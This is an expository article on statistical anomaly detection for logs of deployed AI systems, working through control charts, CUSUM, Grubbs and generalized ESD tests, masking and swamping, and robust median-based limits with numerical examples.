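# Sequential anomaly detection in the logs of deployed AI systems when the baseline drifts

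## What the logs record and what a false-alarm rate means

Sequential anomaly detection means checking a stream of measurements in the order they arrive and raising an alarm when they depart from normal behaviour. The practice comes from factory inspection. According to NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the US standards agency's online statistics handbook, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924. The basic procedure, which has changed little since then, is to measure the process while nothing is wrong, calculate limits from those measurements, and investigate when a new measurement falls outside them.

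Operators of language models and AI agents (models that call software tools and act over many steps) have the same need. Their systems produce more log records than people can read, and a fault may show up only as a small shift in some rate. The factory procedure is hard to apply here because unusual events can occur close together and hide one another, and because normal behaviour changes over time, so limits set in March may be wrong by June. Operators decide whether to take an alarm seriously based on the false-alarm rate, which is how often the monitor alarms when nothing is wrong. Either problem can make that rate inaccurate.

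### From a log record to a monitored score

A record's contents depend on who wrote the logging code. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring, is one project attempting to create a common format, though its rules for generative AI still have the status "Development". Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the basic unit as the record of one call to a model, which ends in either a response or a request to use a tool. For agents, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields such as the operation type, the agent's version, a conversation identifier, any error type, the reason the model stopped generating, and the number of input and output tokens (word fragments).

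Two optional parts of the log are important for monitoring. The first is the field for the model that answered, which is separate from the field for the model requested because a request for "gpt-4" may be answered by "gpt-4-0613". The conventions only recommend this field, so a log can comply with them and not show a version change. The second is the text of prompts and responses, which is opt-in. Leaving it out protects users' privacy, but a refusal or a false statement usually shows only in the text. Without it, an operator can count errors and tokens but will learn much less about the quality of the answers.

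To run a statistical test on logs, an operator must first turn them into numbers. Xie (2026) describes how to do this in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a short discussion piece for *The American Statistician* that argues for a way of setting up the problem and reports no experiment. Xie treats each completed interaction as a triple $(P_t, R_t, U_t)$: the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback that a user, a tool or the environment gives afterwards. From this triple, and if necessary from the history before it, the operator computes the number to be tested, called the **monitored score** $x_t$. It could be a calibration error, a signal that a human corrected the answer, or the error rate for one group of users. Many operators will find it easier to compute one score per interval, such as the share of requests refused in each hour, than one per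 record.

Xie prefers scores that come from the observable history. The model's internal activations may help where they are available, but they differ from model to model, and the operator of a deployed system often can't access them.

The monitor then has an alarm time, which is the first moment at which a running statistic passes a threshold:

$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 1 : W_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t) > b\}$$

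Here $W_t$ is some summary of the scores so far, and the operator chooses $b$ so that false alarms stay rare while the system behaves normally. In the simplest model, the scores follow one distribution, the **baseline** $F_0$, up to an unknown change time and another, $F_1$, afterwards. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. A higher $b$ brings fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and much of the theory is about finding the best trade-off between the two.

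### Outliers, lasting changes and drift

A single outlier is one score far from the rest, such as an hour in which a search tool kept timing out and the error rate tripled. A lasting change shifts the scores to a new level where they stay, as when a model update doubles the refusal rate. **Baseline drift** is a change in normal behaviour over time. For example, a support assistant that gains customers in a new country might receive longer prompts and log higher token counts without any fault in the system.

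A persistent fault and a harmless drift can look identical on a plot. They differ in whether the operator is willing to accept the new behaviour as normal, and no test on the scores alone can determine that. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a release note, a set of labelled answers, or a person's reading of some transcripts.

Outliers can distort the baseline or the test statistic. **Masking** occurs when this distortion prevents another outlier from being flagged, for instance by inflating the standard deviation used to set the limits. **Swamping** occurs when the distortion causes a normal observation to be flagged.

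### The control chart and the CUSUM

A **control chart** plots the score against limits the operator sets from a baseline. If the baseline has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual three-sigma chart raises an alarm whenever a score is above $\mu + 3\sigma$ or below $\mu - 3\sigma$. For example, if an assistant refuses 4% of requests in a normal hour, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the limits are 2.5% and 5.5%, and an hour at 5.6% sets off the alarm.

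If an update raises the average refusal rate by one standard deviation, to 4.5%, the upper limit is then two standard deviations above the average. A normally distributed hourly rate exceeds that limit with probability 0.02275, so the chart takes 44 hours on average to alarm. It takes this long because it tests each hour separately, without using data from earlier hours.

The **CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, keeps them. Let $x_t$ now stand for the score's distance from the baseline mean, in standard deviations. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the chart for upward changes computes

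$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and alarms when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum down at every step, so that ordinary noise does not build up. The reset at zero throws away old evidence that all was well, which would otherwise have to be paid off before a new fault could show. For a shift of a given size the best $k$ is half of it: with independent scores, no chart with the same spacing of false alarms catches that shift sooner on average. A second chart with the signs reversed covers downward changes.

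Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, works through a simulated run in which $k = 0.25$ is subtracted from each score and the alarm threshold is $h = 5.597$. The first score is 1.34, so the sum becomes $1.34 - 0.25 = 1.09$. The second score, 0.45, raises it to 1.29, and the third, −0.13, lowers it to 0.90. The fourth, −0.94, would push the sum below zero, so it resets to zero. After the tenth score the sum is 1.57, and the simulated fault begins at the eleventh. Scores eleven to thirteen are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which take the sum to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, so the alarm comes at the thirteenth score. No score in the run of twenty reaches 3, so a three-sigma chart would not have raised an alarm.

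The example makes the method look somewhat faster than it usually is. The simulated shift was only about 0.45 standard deviations of the plotted score, but the three scores that triggered the alarm average 2. An approximation on the same slides gives an average delay of about 22 observations for a shift of that size, so an alarm on the third was luck. The slides also estimate when the change happened by taking the observation after the sum was last zero. In this run that is the eighth score, which is three too early. Such a date is a rough guide for an operator who wants to know which software release caused a problem.

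For large changes the simpler chart does as well or better. NIST tabulates the average number of observations before an alarm on normal data:

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=4$ | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | Three-sigma chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing wrong) | 336 | 930 | 371 |
| 0.25 | 74.2 | 140 | 281 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 10.4 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 3.34 | 4.01 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.57 | 2.00 |

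The columns are not exactly comparable, because the CUSUM figures are for a chart that detects shifts in one direction, while the three-sigma figures are for limits on both sides. Running a CUSUM in each direction adds the false alarms of the two together, which lowers the CUSUM figures in the first row to 168 and 465. Even with that correction, CUSUM is still clearly better for small shifts.

### Three measures of false alarms

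People use "false-alarm rate" for at least three different quantities, and a monitor that looks strict on one can look hopeless on another.

The **per-look false-alarm rate** is the probability that a single test alarms when nothing is wrong. For three-sigma limits on normally distributed data, it is 0.00135 on each side, or 0.0027 in total. The **average run length** is the expected number of observations until a false alarm. If the looks are independent and each has rate $p$, it equals $1/p$, here about 370. The **lifetime false-alarm probability** is the chance that the monitor alarms at least once during its whole run when nothing is wrong. After $n$ independent looks, it is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

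For one metric that a monitor reads every hour, an average run length of 370 readings is a little over fifteen days, but the time to the first false alarm varies widely. Half of all first false alarms occur within about 257 readings, which is less than eleven days, and the chance of at least one within 370 readings is 63%. Over a year, or 8,760 readings, at least one false alarm is almost certain.

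False alarms add up quickly as the number of tests grows. A team that runs one test a day at the 5% level, with independent results, has a $1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$ chance of at least one false alarm in a month. A team that checks 100 metrics hourly against three-sigma limits runs 2,400 tests a day and can expect $2{,}400 \times 0.0027 \approx 6.5$ false alarms a day. This average holds even when the metrics are correlated, because expected counts add whether or not the events are independent. Correlation does cluster the alarms, so the team might see none for several days and then forty in one hour, all caused by one harmless fluctuation that the metrics share.

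Factory engineers have long known a version of this problem. To make the three-sigma chart more sensitive, they added the Western Electric rules, which also raise an alarm on patterns such as two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations, or eight in a row on the same side of the centre line. According to figures NIST cites, the added rules cut the average run length from 371 points to about 92, which would mean about 26 false alarms a day on 100 hourly metrics.

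An operator can widen the limits instead. To hold the lifetime false-alarm probability of one hourly metric to 5% over a year, the limits must be at about 4.5 standard deviations. Wider limits delay detection. A shift of three standard deviations takes about sixteen readings to detect on average, compared with two on the three-sigma chart. If 100 metrics share the same 5%, the limits widen to about 5.4 standard deviations, and detecting that shift takes more than a hundred readings on average. An operator can also bound the lifetime probability with an e-process, a running measure of evidence against the baseline that can be checked at any time without inflating false alarms.

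Repeated testing also raises the false-alarm rate in a less visible way. An analyst who reruns an ordinary significance test each morning on all the data so far, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm because each rerun is another chance for one. Xie cites this problem, known as optional stopping, as one reason guarantees for deployed models should hold at every moment of the stream.

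### Where deployment breaks the arithmetic

All of these figures depend on the assumptions that the scores are independent, that the baseline distribution is known and roughly normal, and that the inputs keep coming from the same source. None of these assumptions holds well for the logs of AI systems.

Independence fails because one record affects the next. Users react to earlier answers, agents retry failed calls, and one long conversation may supply dozens of records in a row. Bourazas shows the effect on a CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 200. When each score keeps half of the previous score's deviation from the mean, the true average run length is 38, which means about five times as many false alarms. When successive scores tend to alternate around the mean to the same degree, it is 743, and the chart detects changes more slowly. The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model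 to the baseline and run the chart on the model's prediction errors. This works only while the model still describes the system, so drift can still make the fitted model inaccurate.

The operator also doesn't know the baseline, so someone has to estimate it. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to take at least 25 samples of four measurements each before concluding that a process was stable, and NIST warns that limits estimated from little data can behave quite differently from the textbook figures. Counts of rare events add another difficulty because their distribution is lopsided. For events that average 0.8 per interval, the chance of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit is 0.009, almost seven times the normal-curve figure. The lower limit falls below zero, so the chart can never alarm on a decrease. Tool failures per hour or flagged conversations per day may well be counts of this kind.

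In the older machine learning literature, drift mostly meant a change in the data or in how labels relate to it. Xie points out that a deployed language model system can also drift when the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools, its users' feedback, or its refusal policy changes. For the same reasons, Xie considers exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the records carries no information, hard to defend for such systems. Several distribution-free methods that might otherwise replace the normal curve depend on this assumption in their classical form.

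A chart that detects faults quickly also raises false alarms quickly when the baseline drifts. If a harmless change in traffic moves a score by one standard deviation and the operator keeps the old baseline, the three-sigma chart alarms every 44 readings on average. That would be the detection delay if the shift were a fault, but here it is the average run length between false alarms, down from 370. If all 100 metrics drift that far, false alarms rise from 6.5 a day to about 55. The CUSUM with $h = 4$ is more sensitive to a shift of this size and alarms after about eight readings, so its false-alarm rate is even higher.

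Updating the baseline is the obvious response to drift, but engineers advise doing it seldom. A control chart compares present with past performance, and NIST says that changing the limits frequently would negate its usefulness. NIST accepts recalculating them after at least 30 new points with no known change to the process, after a major change in the process, or after a known event such as a power failure. A factory manager usually knows when a machine has been replaced, but an operator who rents a model from another company may not know when the model has been replaced. If the limits follow the data automatically, a fault that develops slowly becomes part of the baseline and never sets off an alarm.

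### The state of monitoring practice

Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed the state of monitoring practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published in March 2026 and written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals with AI testing. They started with 23 papers and followed citations and suggestions until they had 87. They also held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI consortium. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, and two reviewers sorted the statements into themes.

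That makes it a catalogue of what practitioners find difficult. It does not measure how many operators monitor their systems or what false-alarm rates they accept, and its literature search stopped at June 2025, nine months before publication. It is still useful evidence of which problems people run into, several of which we would expect from the arithmetic above.

The list of barriers includes detecting drift. Attendees asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how to watch for drift when monitoring quickly leads to interventions that change the system. Some asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. Labels showing whether answers were right often arrive late, cost too much or never come, so operators tend to rely on scores that are easy to compute but only loosely related to quality.

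In a distributed system, the model, the retrieval service and the tools may each keep their own records, and someone has to join them before scoring a trajectory. With many agents, communication delays also prevent anyone from recording all their states at the same instant. A missing or late batch of records can then look like a change in behaviour.

The most general complaint Rao and colleagues found was about guidance, with repeated calls for standards on what to measure and how. One attendee said that people ignore the uncertainty of the monitoring measurements themselves. How often to monitor remained an open question, and somebody asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The answer depends partly on false alarms, because a team that goes from weekly to hourly checks without changing its limits gets 168 times as many. Attendees also found it unclear what to do once an anomaly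 turns up. A team with 100 metrics on hourly three-sigma limits would face that question six or seven times a day with nothing wrong.

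## Three outliers that hide one another in a sample of 54 values

The limits in the calculations above came from clean data, which operators rarely have. Last month's log usually includes last month's incidents, which widen the limits that should catch the next one. In 1983, Bernard Rosner published a test designed for several outliers at once in *Technometrics*, along with a small dataset that shows this problem. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* reproduces all 54 values. Forty-one of them lie between 1 and 3, the smallest is −0.25, and the five largest are 4.30, 4.64, 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01.

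### Grubbs's test finds nothing

The standard test for a single outlier is named after Frank Grubbs, a statistician at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. It measures how far the most extreme value lies from the sample mean $\bar x$, in units of the sample standard deviation $s$:

$$G = \frac{\max_i |x_i - \bar x|}{s}$$

Rosner's sample has a mean of 2.321 and a standard deviation of 1.183, so the most extreme value, 6.01, gives $G = 3.119$. The analyst compares this with a critical value, which the most extreme of $N$ independent normal values would exceed with a chosen small probability $\alpha$. According to NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, it is

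$$\frac{N-1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{N-2+t^2}}$$

where $t$ is the point that a Student's t variable with $N-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2N)$. The division by $2N$ is there because any of the $N$ values could be the extreme one, on either side. With $N = 54$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, $t$ is about 3.51 and the critical value is 3.159. Since 3.119 is smaller, the analyst concludes that there are no outliers and stops.

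### The generalized ESD test finds three

Rosner's generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, or **generalized ESD test**, starts with the same calculation but does not stop there. The analyst first chooses an upper limit $r$ on the number of outliers. The next steps are to compute the statistic, now called $R_1$, remove the most extreme value, recompute the mean and standard deviation from the rest, and compute $R_2$. This continues until $r$ values are gone. If the sample starts with $n$ values, $m = n-i+1$ of them are left at step $i$, and the critical value for $R_i$ is

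$$\lambda_i = \frac{m-1}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{m-2+t^2}}$$

Here $t$ is the value that a Student's t variable with $m-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2m)$. The number of outliers is the largest $i$ for which $R_i > \lambda_i$, even if $R_j \le \lambda_j$ for some smaller $j$.

Rosner set $r = 10$. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, the manual page for the agency's own software, gives the value removed at each step:

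| $i$ | Value removed | $R_i$ | $\lambda_i$ at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.01 | 3.119 | 3.159 |
| 2 | 5.42 | 2.943 | 3.151 |
| 3 | 5.34 | **3.179** | **3.144** |
| 4 | 4.64 | 2.810 | 3.136 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 2.816 | 3.128 |
| 6 | 4.30 | 2.848 | 3.120 |
| 7 | 3.68 | 2.279 | 3.112 |
| 8 | 3.59 | 2.310 | 3.103 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 2.102 | 3.094 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 2.067 | 3.085 |

Only the third comparison succeeds, so the test gives three outliers: 6.01, 5.42 and 5.34.

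Removing 6.01 lowers the standard deviation $s$ from 1.183 to 1.077, but the next value, 5.42, is enough closer to the centre that the statistic still falls. Removing 5.42 lowers $s$ again, to 0.991. The next value, 5.34, is almost as large as 5.42, so this time the statistic rises and crosses its critical value. Once all three are removed, the mean is 2.128 and the standard deviation is 0.894. The three values lie 4.3, 3.7 and 3.6 standard deviations from the mean on that baseline, compared with 3.1, 2.6 and 2.6 in the full sample.

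The ESD test's critical value $\lambda_i$ is exactly Grubbs's critical value for the $m$ values still in the sample. If an analyst repeats Grubbs's test and recomputes the critical value after each removal, the two procedures use the same critical values and differ only in when they stop. This difference seems smaller than the one NIST describes, which is that the ESD test adjusts its critical values in a way that repeated use of Grubbs's test does not.

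The margins are also small. The third statistic exceeds its critical value by 0.036, and the first falls short by 0.040. At the 10% level, the ESD test still finds three outliers, while an analyst repeating Grubbs's test would reject 6.01 and then stop at 5.42. At 2.5%, the ESD test finds none. *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) recommends a low significance level such as 1%, at which the test would find no outliers in Rosner's sample.

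### Why equal spikes cannot cross the limit

Rosner's outliers are moderate. With larger ones the effect does not go away, and in a short window it has a hard ceiling.

Suppose a window holds $n$ values, of which $k$ are spikes of height $H$ and the rest are near zero, with noise too small to matter beside $H$. The mean is $kH/n$, so each spike lies $H(n-k)/n$ above it. The squared deviations of all $n$ values add up to $k(n-k)H^2/n$, which makes the standard deviation

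$$s = H\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}}$$

Dividing the spike's deviation by $s$ gives its score:

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{kn}}$$

The height $H$ has cancelled. A spike ten times as high also raises the standard deviation tenfold, so its score stays the same. For $n = 30$ the score is 5.29 with one spike, 3.68 with two and 2.95 with three. Three equal incidents in a 30-day window therefore can't cross a three-sigma limit, however severe they are. Grubbs's test has a critical value of 2.91 for 30 values, so it would barely catch three enormous spikes and would miss four.

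The ceiling also applies when the spikes are unequal. In any set of $n$ numbers, if $k$ values lie at least $d$ above the mean, the others must lie far enough below it to balance them, which sets a minimum for $s$. So $k$ values on the same side can never all score above $z$. One of them can if it is much larger than the others, but it then hides the smaller ones.

Setting $z > 3$ and solving for $n$ shows that the window needs at least $10k+1$ values. If a tenth of the window consists of equal spikes, a three-sigma limit flags none of them. A longer window helps only if it brings in clean data faster than new incidents.

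For a single spike, the ceiling reduces to $(n-1)/\sqrt n$. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality engineers, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) credit this result to a 1988 paper by Shiffler. With ten values the ceiling is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule can never flag anything in a sample that small. They illustrate the problem with eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 followed by 8.2 and 8.3. The last two are obviously wrong, yet their scores are only 1.87 and 1.91. The formula for $n = 10$ and $k = 2$ gives 1.90.

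A live monitor usually leaves the new value out of its own baseline and compares today's score with the previous 30 days. This removes the ceiling on the score only for the first incident, when the window contains no earlier spikes. If the 30 earlier days contain $k$ spikes of height $H$, their mean is still $kH/n$ and their standard deviation is still the $s$ above. A new spike of the same height lies $H(n-k)/n$ above that mean, so its score is the same $z$, with $k$ now counting only the earlier spikes. The second large incident can score at most 5.29 and the third 3.68, which are both high enough to set off the alarm, but the fourth can score at most 2.95, which is too low.

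Real noise makes this worse. If each incident is five standard deviations above the mean of normal days, a new one scores about 3.6 when the window contains one earlier incident and about 2.9 when it contains two. The chart then misses the third incident, which would have been obvious if the window held only normal days. Earlier incidents have much more difficulty inflating limits based on the median.

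### Inward, outward and block tests

Analysts have three main ways to test for several outliers. An **inward test** starts with the most extreme value, removes it if it is rejected as an outlier, then repeats on the remaining values until one passes. Repeating Grubbs's test is one example, and on Rosner's data it stops at the first value without removing any.

An **outward test** sets aside everything more extreme than the least extreme suspect, tests that suspect, and works back towards the largest value until one tests as an outlier. The generalized ESD test removes values from the outside in, but its decision rule is outward. On Rosner's data, this amounts to checking 3.30 first, with nine values already removed, then 0.68, and so on until 5.34 crosses its limit. The two more extreme values then also count as outliers and need not pass their own tests.

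A **block test** takes a fixed number of suspects together and declares either all of them outliers or none. NIST's *Tietjen-Moore Test for Outliers* describes the standard version. It takes the $k$ values farthest from the mean and computes

$$E_k = \frac{\text{sum of squared deviations without the } k \text{ suspects}}{\text{sum of squared deviations of the full sample}}$$

A ratio near zero means that the suspected outliers account for most of the spread. The analyst finds the critical value by simulating normal samples, typically 10,000. The analyst must also specify $k$ exactly. If $k$ is too low, the outliers left in the sample can mask the ones in the block. If it is too high, the real outliers can swamp ordinary values in the block, so that the test flags those too.

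Eight uranium measurements that NIST uses to demonstrate Grubbs's test also illustrate swamping. Seven lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and the eighth is 245.57. Grubbs's test rejects the eighth with $G = 2.469$, just under the maximum possible value of 2.475 for a sample of eight. If an analyst expects two outliers and runs the block test with $k = 2$, the test also rejects 199.31. The high value pulls the mean up to 206.4, above the other seven, so the lowest value, 199.31, is the second farthest from the mean. Removing both leaves a ratio of 0.0034. In a clean normal sample of eight, the probability of a ratio that low is under 1 in 50,000, so the test declares both values outliers. Yet 199.31 is only 1.3 standard deviations below the mean of the seven ordinary measurements. Removing 245.57 alone lowers the ratio to 0.0049, so that value accounts for nearly all the evidence against the pair.

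It is harder to say which answer is right in a more famous dataset, the residuals from 15 measurements of the size of Venus made by a Lieutenant Herndon in 1846. The extremes are −1.40 and 1.01. Grubbs tests them one at a time. The low value scores 2.574 against a critical value of 2.409, so he rejects it. Without it, the standard deviation falls from 0.551 to 0.401 and the high value scores 2.22, which chance alone would exceed more than 5% of the time, so he keeps it. The block test on the same pair gives a ratio of 0.292 against a critical value of 0.317, and NIST concludes that both are outliers. About half of the total squared deviation comes from −1.40 and a fifth from 1.01. We can't tell from the 15 values alone whether 1.01 was a good measurement that the block test swamped or an error that Grubbs missed.

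### What simulations show

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) compares the procedures on simulated data, where the analyst knows which values are outliers. The ordinary values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. In the main comparison, each sample has 50 values. Each sequential test allows up to ten outliers and has a 10% chance of a false alarm on a sample without outliers.

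Their inward test divides each suspect by the sum of the sample without its ten largest values, so that outliers can't inflate the yardstick. The outward test in the table divides each suspect by the sum of itself and everything smaller. The block test gets the correct number of outliers in advance, an advantage no operator would have. A fourth method fits a mixture of an exponential curve and a bell-shaped bump. The table gives the share of 5,000 runs in which each method found any outliers:

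| Simulated sample | Inward | Outward | Block | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| One outlier near 7 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Five outliers clustered near 5 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Five dispersed outliers above all ordinary values | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Even with its protected scale estimate, the inward test detects the cluster of five outliers in only 4% of runs, less often than it raises a false alarm on clean data. The largest of 50 exponential values averages about 4.5, so a single value near 5 is unremarkable. Five of them together are very unusual, but a test that starts with the largest value and stops there doesn't count the others. The outward test starts further in and reaches the gap below the cluster first.

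When there was only one outlier, the outward test found it less than half as often as the inward test did. The outward test makes up to ten comparisons, so each must be stricter to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%, and Wheatley and Sornette had to run each one at the 1.8% level. When the outward test wrongly rejected a clean sample, it declared a median of six outliers, compared with one for the inward test. With five dispersed outliers, both tests tended to overcount, with medians of six for the outward test and seven for the inward test.

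In a separate experiment, Wheatley and Sornette ran block tests of every size from one to ten on 2,000 samples of 30 values. Masking was worst when the outliers were clustered. Swamping was widespread even with a single large outlier, because the tests kept rejecting when the block was larger than the true number of outliers. An analyst therefore can't find the right block size by trying every size and keeping the one with the smallest p-value.

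Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius (2019) ran a larger comparison for normal data in *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models*. They placed a known number of outliers in the range clean samples rarely reach, repeated each setting 100,000 times, and counted the outliers each test missed (masking) and the ordinary values it flagged (swamping). They set every test to a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

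The worst swamping came from a test by Hawkins, which adds up the scores of the largest values in groups of one, two and so on up to a limit. It tended to flag as many values as the limit allowed, however many outliers there were. With 100 values, a limit of five and one very remote outlier, it found the outlier but also flagged an average of 3.99 ordinary values. With two outliers, that average was 3.00.

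Rosner's test rarely flagged ordinary values, averaging about 0.05 per sample even in samples of 1,000. Its weakness was masking, which depended heavily on the limit $r$. When 100 values included ten outliers, at an average of ten standard deviations beyond the edge of the normal zone, the test with a limit of five missed five of them because it could flag no more than five. When the ten outliers were bunched just beyond the edge, it missed them all, because the outliers still in the sample kept the standard deviation so high that none of the five comparisons succeeded.

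Setting a high limit did almost no harm. With five outliers among 100 values, the test missed the same number on average with a limit of 15 as with 40, and slightly more with a limit of five. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius therefore recommend setting the limit at 40% of the sample size. Even then, the test missed an average of 6.9 of the ten bunched outliers. Their own method, which bases its baseline on the median and other estimates that outliers barely affect, missed 2.2. They were testing their own proposal, but the size of the gap fits the derivation above, since Rosner's test includes every outlier not yet removed when it calculates the mean and standard deviation.

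### What the 5% refers to

The critical values of the ESD test control the probability that a clean sample of $n$ independent normal values yields any outliers at all. Making ten comparisons at 5% does not raise this probability far above 5%, because the comparisons overlap heavily. In a clean sample the first statistic exceeds its limit 5% of the time, and once the most extreme values are removed, the later statistics rarely exceed theirs unless the first did. According to NIST, Rosner's simulations found the approximation very accurate for samples of 25 or more and reasonably accurate from 15. But Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius found that the true rate differs considerably from the nominal one in small samples, so an operator with a 30-day window would do well to simulate it.

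The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so a monitor that tests the previous 30 days every day will report outliers on about 18 days a year even when nothing is wrong. These reports will cluster, because an extreme day stays in the window for a month.

The 5% false-alarm rate also no longer holds if the analyst chooses the limit $r$ after seeing the results. In Rosner's data, a limit of one or two gives no outliers, and a limit from three to ten gives three. Raising the limit until a comparison succeeds adds chances for a false alarm, while lowering it can hide an awkward finding. NIST advises setting the limit a little high when the analyst is unsure, and the simulations support that.

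### When the values are not normal or independent

The ESD test assumes that the data, apart from any outliers, are normally distributed, so it can indicate outliers simply because the whole distribution has a different shape. This may have happened with Rosner's sample. NIST calls its normality questionable on the basis of a probability plot, and recommends always checking such a plot alongside the test. A gap of 0.70, from 4.64 to 5.34, separates the three outliers from the rest, but the gap from 3.68 to 4.30 is almost as wide, at 0.62. A long right tail would look like this, so the "outliers" could simply be the end of one. Many numbers from AI logs, such as response times and token counts, have long right tails. Taking logarithms before running the test often helps if all the values are positive.

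Wheatley and Sornette measured how assuming the wrong distribution affects the false-alarm rate. They tested for three outliers at the 10% level, assuming exponential data, in samples of 30 values with no outliers, drawn from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail. At one such setting, the false-alarm rate was between 30% and 50%, depending on the statistic. A powerful test for exponential data failed to reject the assumption about half the time. An operator with a month of daily scores could therefore easily have a false-alarm rate several times the intended one and see no sign of it in the data.

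Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that outliers can also come from structure the analyst has ignored, as when a sample mixes morning and afternoon measurements. Similarly, a few weekend days among many weekdays in a log could look like outliers.

Independence matters because the critical values are calculated for independent draws from one distribution. When neighbouring values are strongly correlated, 30 days contain much less information about the normal spread than 30 independent draws would. The scores may stay close together for a month and then move to another ordinary level, which looks extreme compared with that month's narrow spread. Faults in deployed systems also tend to last for days, so a single fault can produce several similar spikes in one window.

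A lasting change is the extreme case. Suppose a score jumps to a much higher level and stays there, and the monitor compares each day with the previous 30. As with separate incidents, the three-sigma chart raises an alarm on each of the first three days but not on the fourth, and it raises no more alarms after that. By the sixteenth day, when half the window is at the new level, another day at that level is only 0.98 standard deviations above the window's mean. The operator gets three false alarms and then a suitable baseline if the change was harmless drift, but has only those three days to act on an alarm about a real fault before the monitor treats it as normal.

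## Server metrics with daily cycles and software updates

Rosner's test is designed for values that form one bell-shaped cluster with a few outliers. Server metrics rarely follow this pattern, because traffic rises by day and falls at night. A reading that is normal at noon may be a clear sign of trouble at four in the morning, yet still lie well within the range of the whole series. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal, 2017) describes how Twitter handled this problem when monitoring processor use, memory, request rates and tweets per minute.

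They began with the three-sigma rule, which caught large spikes but missed anomalies inside the daily range, even when they split the series in two and set separate limits for each half. Moving averages smoothed most of those anomalies away. The ESD test on raw readings missed some real anomalies because the day's peaks and troughs form separate clusters, which raised the standard deviation by up to 5%. Their final method, **Seasonal Hybrid ESD**, removes the daily cycle, then runs the test with limits based on the median.

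### From a raw reading to a robust score

The first step is to estimate the seasonal component $S_t$, the part of each reading that the time of day explains. Hochenbaum and colleagues use a variant of STL, a standard decomposition method. The method groups the readings by their position in the cycle, so that all the 9 a.m. values form one group, and smooths each group with local regression. It can then repeat the calculation with less weight on points that fit badly and no weight on points whose residual is more than six times the median residual.

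Ordinary STL would next subtract a slowly moving trend. At Twitter this created anomalies that were not in the data. When a fault lasted for some time, the trend rose to follow it, and subtracting the trend left a false dip in the residual. Hochenbaum and colleagues therefore subtract the median $\tilde X$ of the whole series, which a fault of moderate length barely moves:

$$r_t = X_t - S_t - \tilde X$$

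Any trend stays in the residual, so the method suits short windows. The same engineers had developed a separate technique for longer series. *A Novel Technique for Long-Term Anomaly Detection in the Cloud* (Vallis, Hochenbaum and Kejariwal, 2014) presents it as a way to handle strong underlying trends.

The third step replaces the standard deviation with the **median absolute deviation** (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median. For normally distributed data, 1.4826 times the MAD estimates the standard deviation. The last step is the generalized ESD test, with the median and MAD in place of the mean and standard deviation.

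Suppose a service has a median of 600 requests over the whole day but usually gets 200 at 4 a.m., so the seasonal component at 4 a.m. is −400. A 4 a.m. reading of 500 looks unremarkable in the raw series, but its residual is $500 + 400 - 600 = 300$. If the MAD of the residuals is 40, its score is $300 / (1.4826 \times 40) \approx 5.1$.

### How much bad data the limits can survive

The **breakdown point** of an estimate is the smallest share of bad values that can move it arbitrarily far. One bad value can do this to the mean or the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as the sample grows. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about 50%. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) explains that this is the best possible value because the clean data have to be in the majority. The interquartile range, another common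 measure of spread, has a breakdown point of 25%.

Suppose an assistant has these refusal rates over fifteen days, in percent: 4.1, 3.8, 4.0, 4.3, 3.9, 9.0, 4.2, 4.0, 3.7, 9.4, 4.1, 4.4, 8.8, 3.9 and 4.2. The three spikes raise the mean to 5.05 and the standard deviation to 2.09, but the median is 4.1 and the MAD is 0.2, which gives a scale of 0.297.

| Day's refusal rate | Score from mean and standard deviation | Score from median and MAD |
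|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 2.08 | 17.9 |
| 9.0% | 1.89 | 16.5 |
| 8.8% | 1.79 | 15.9 |
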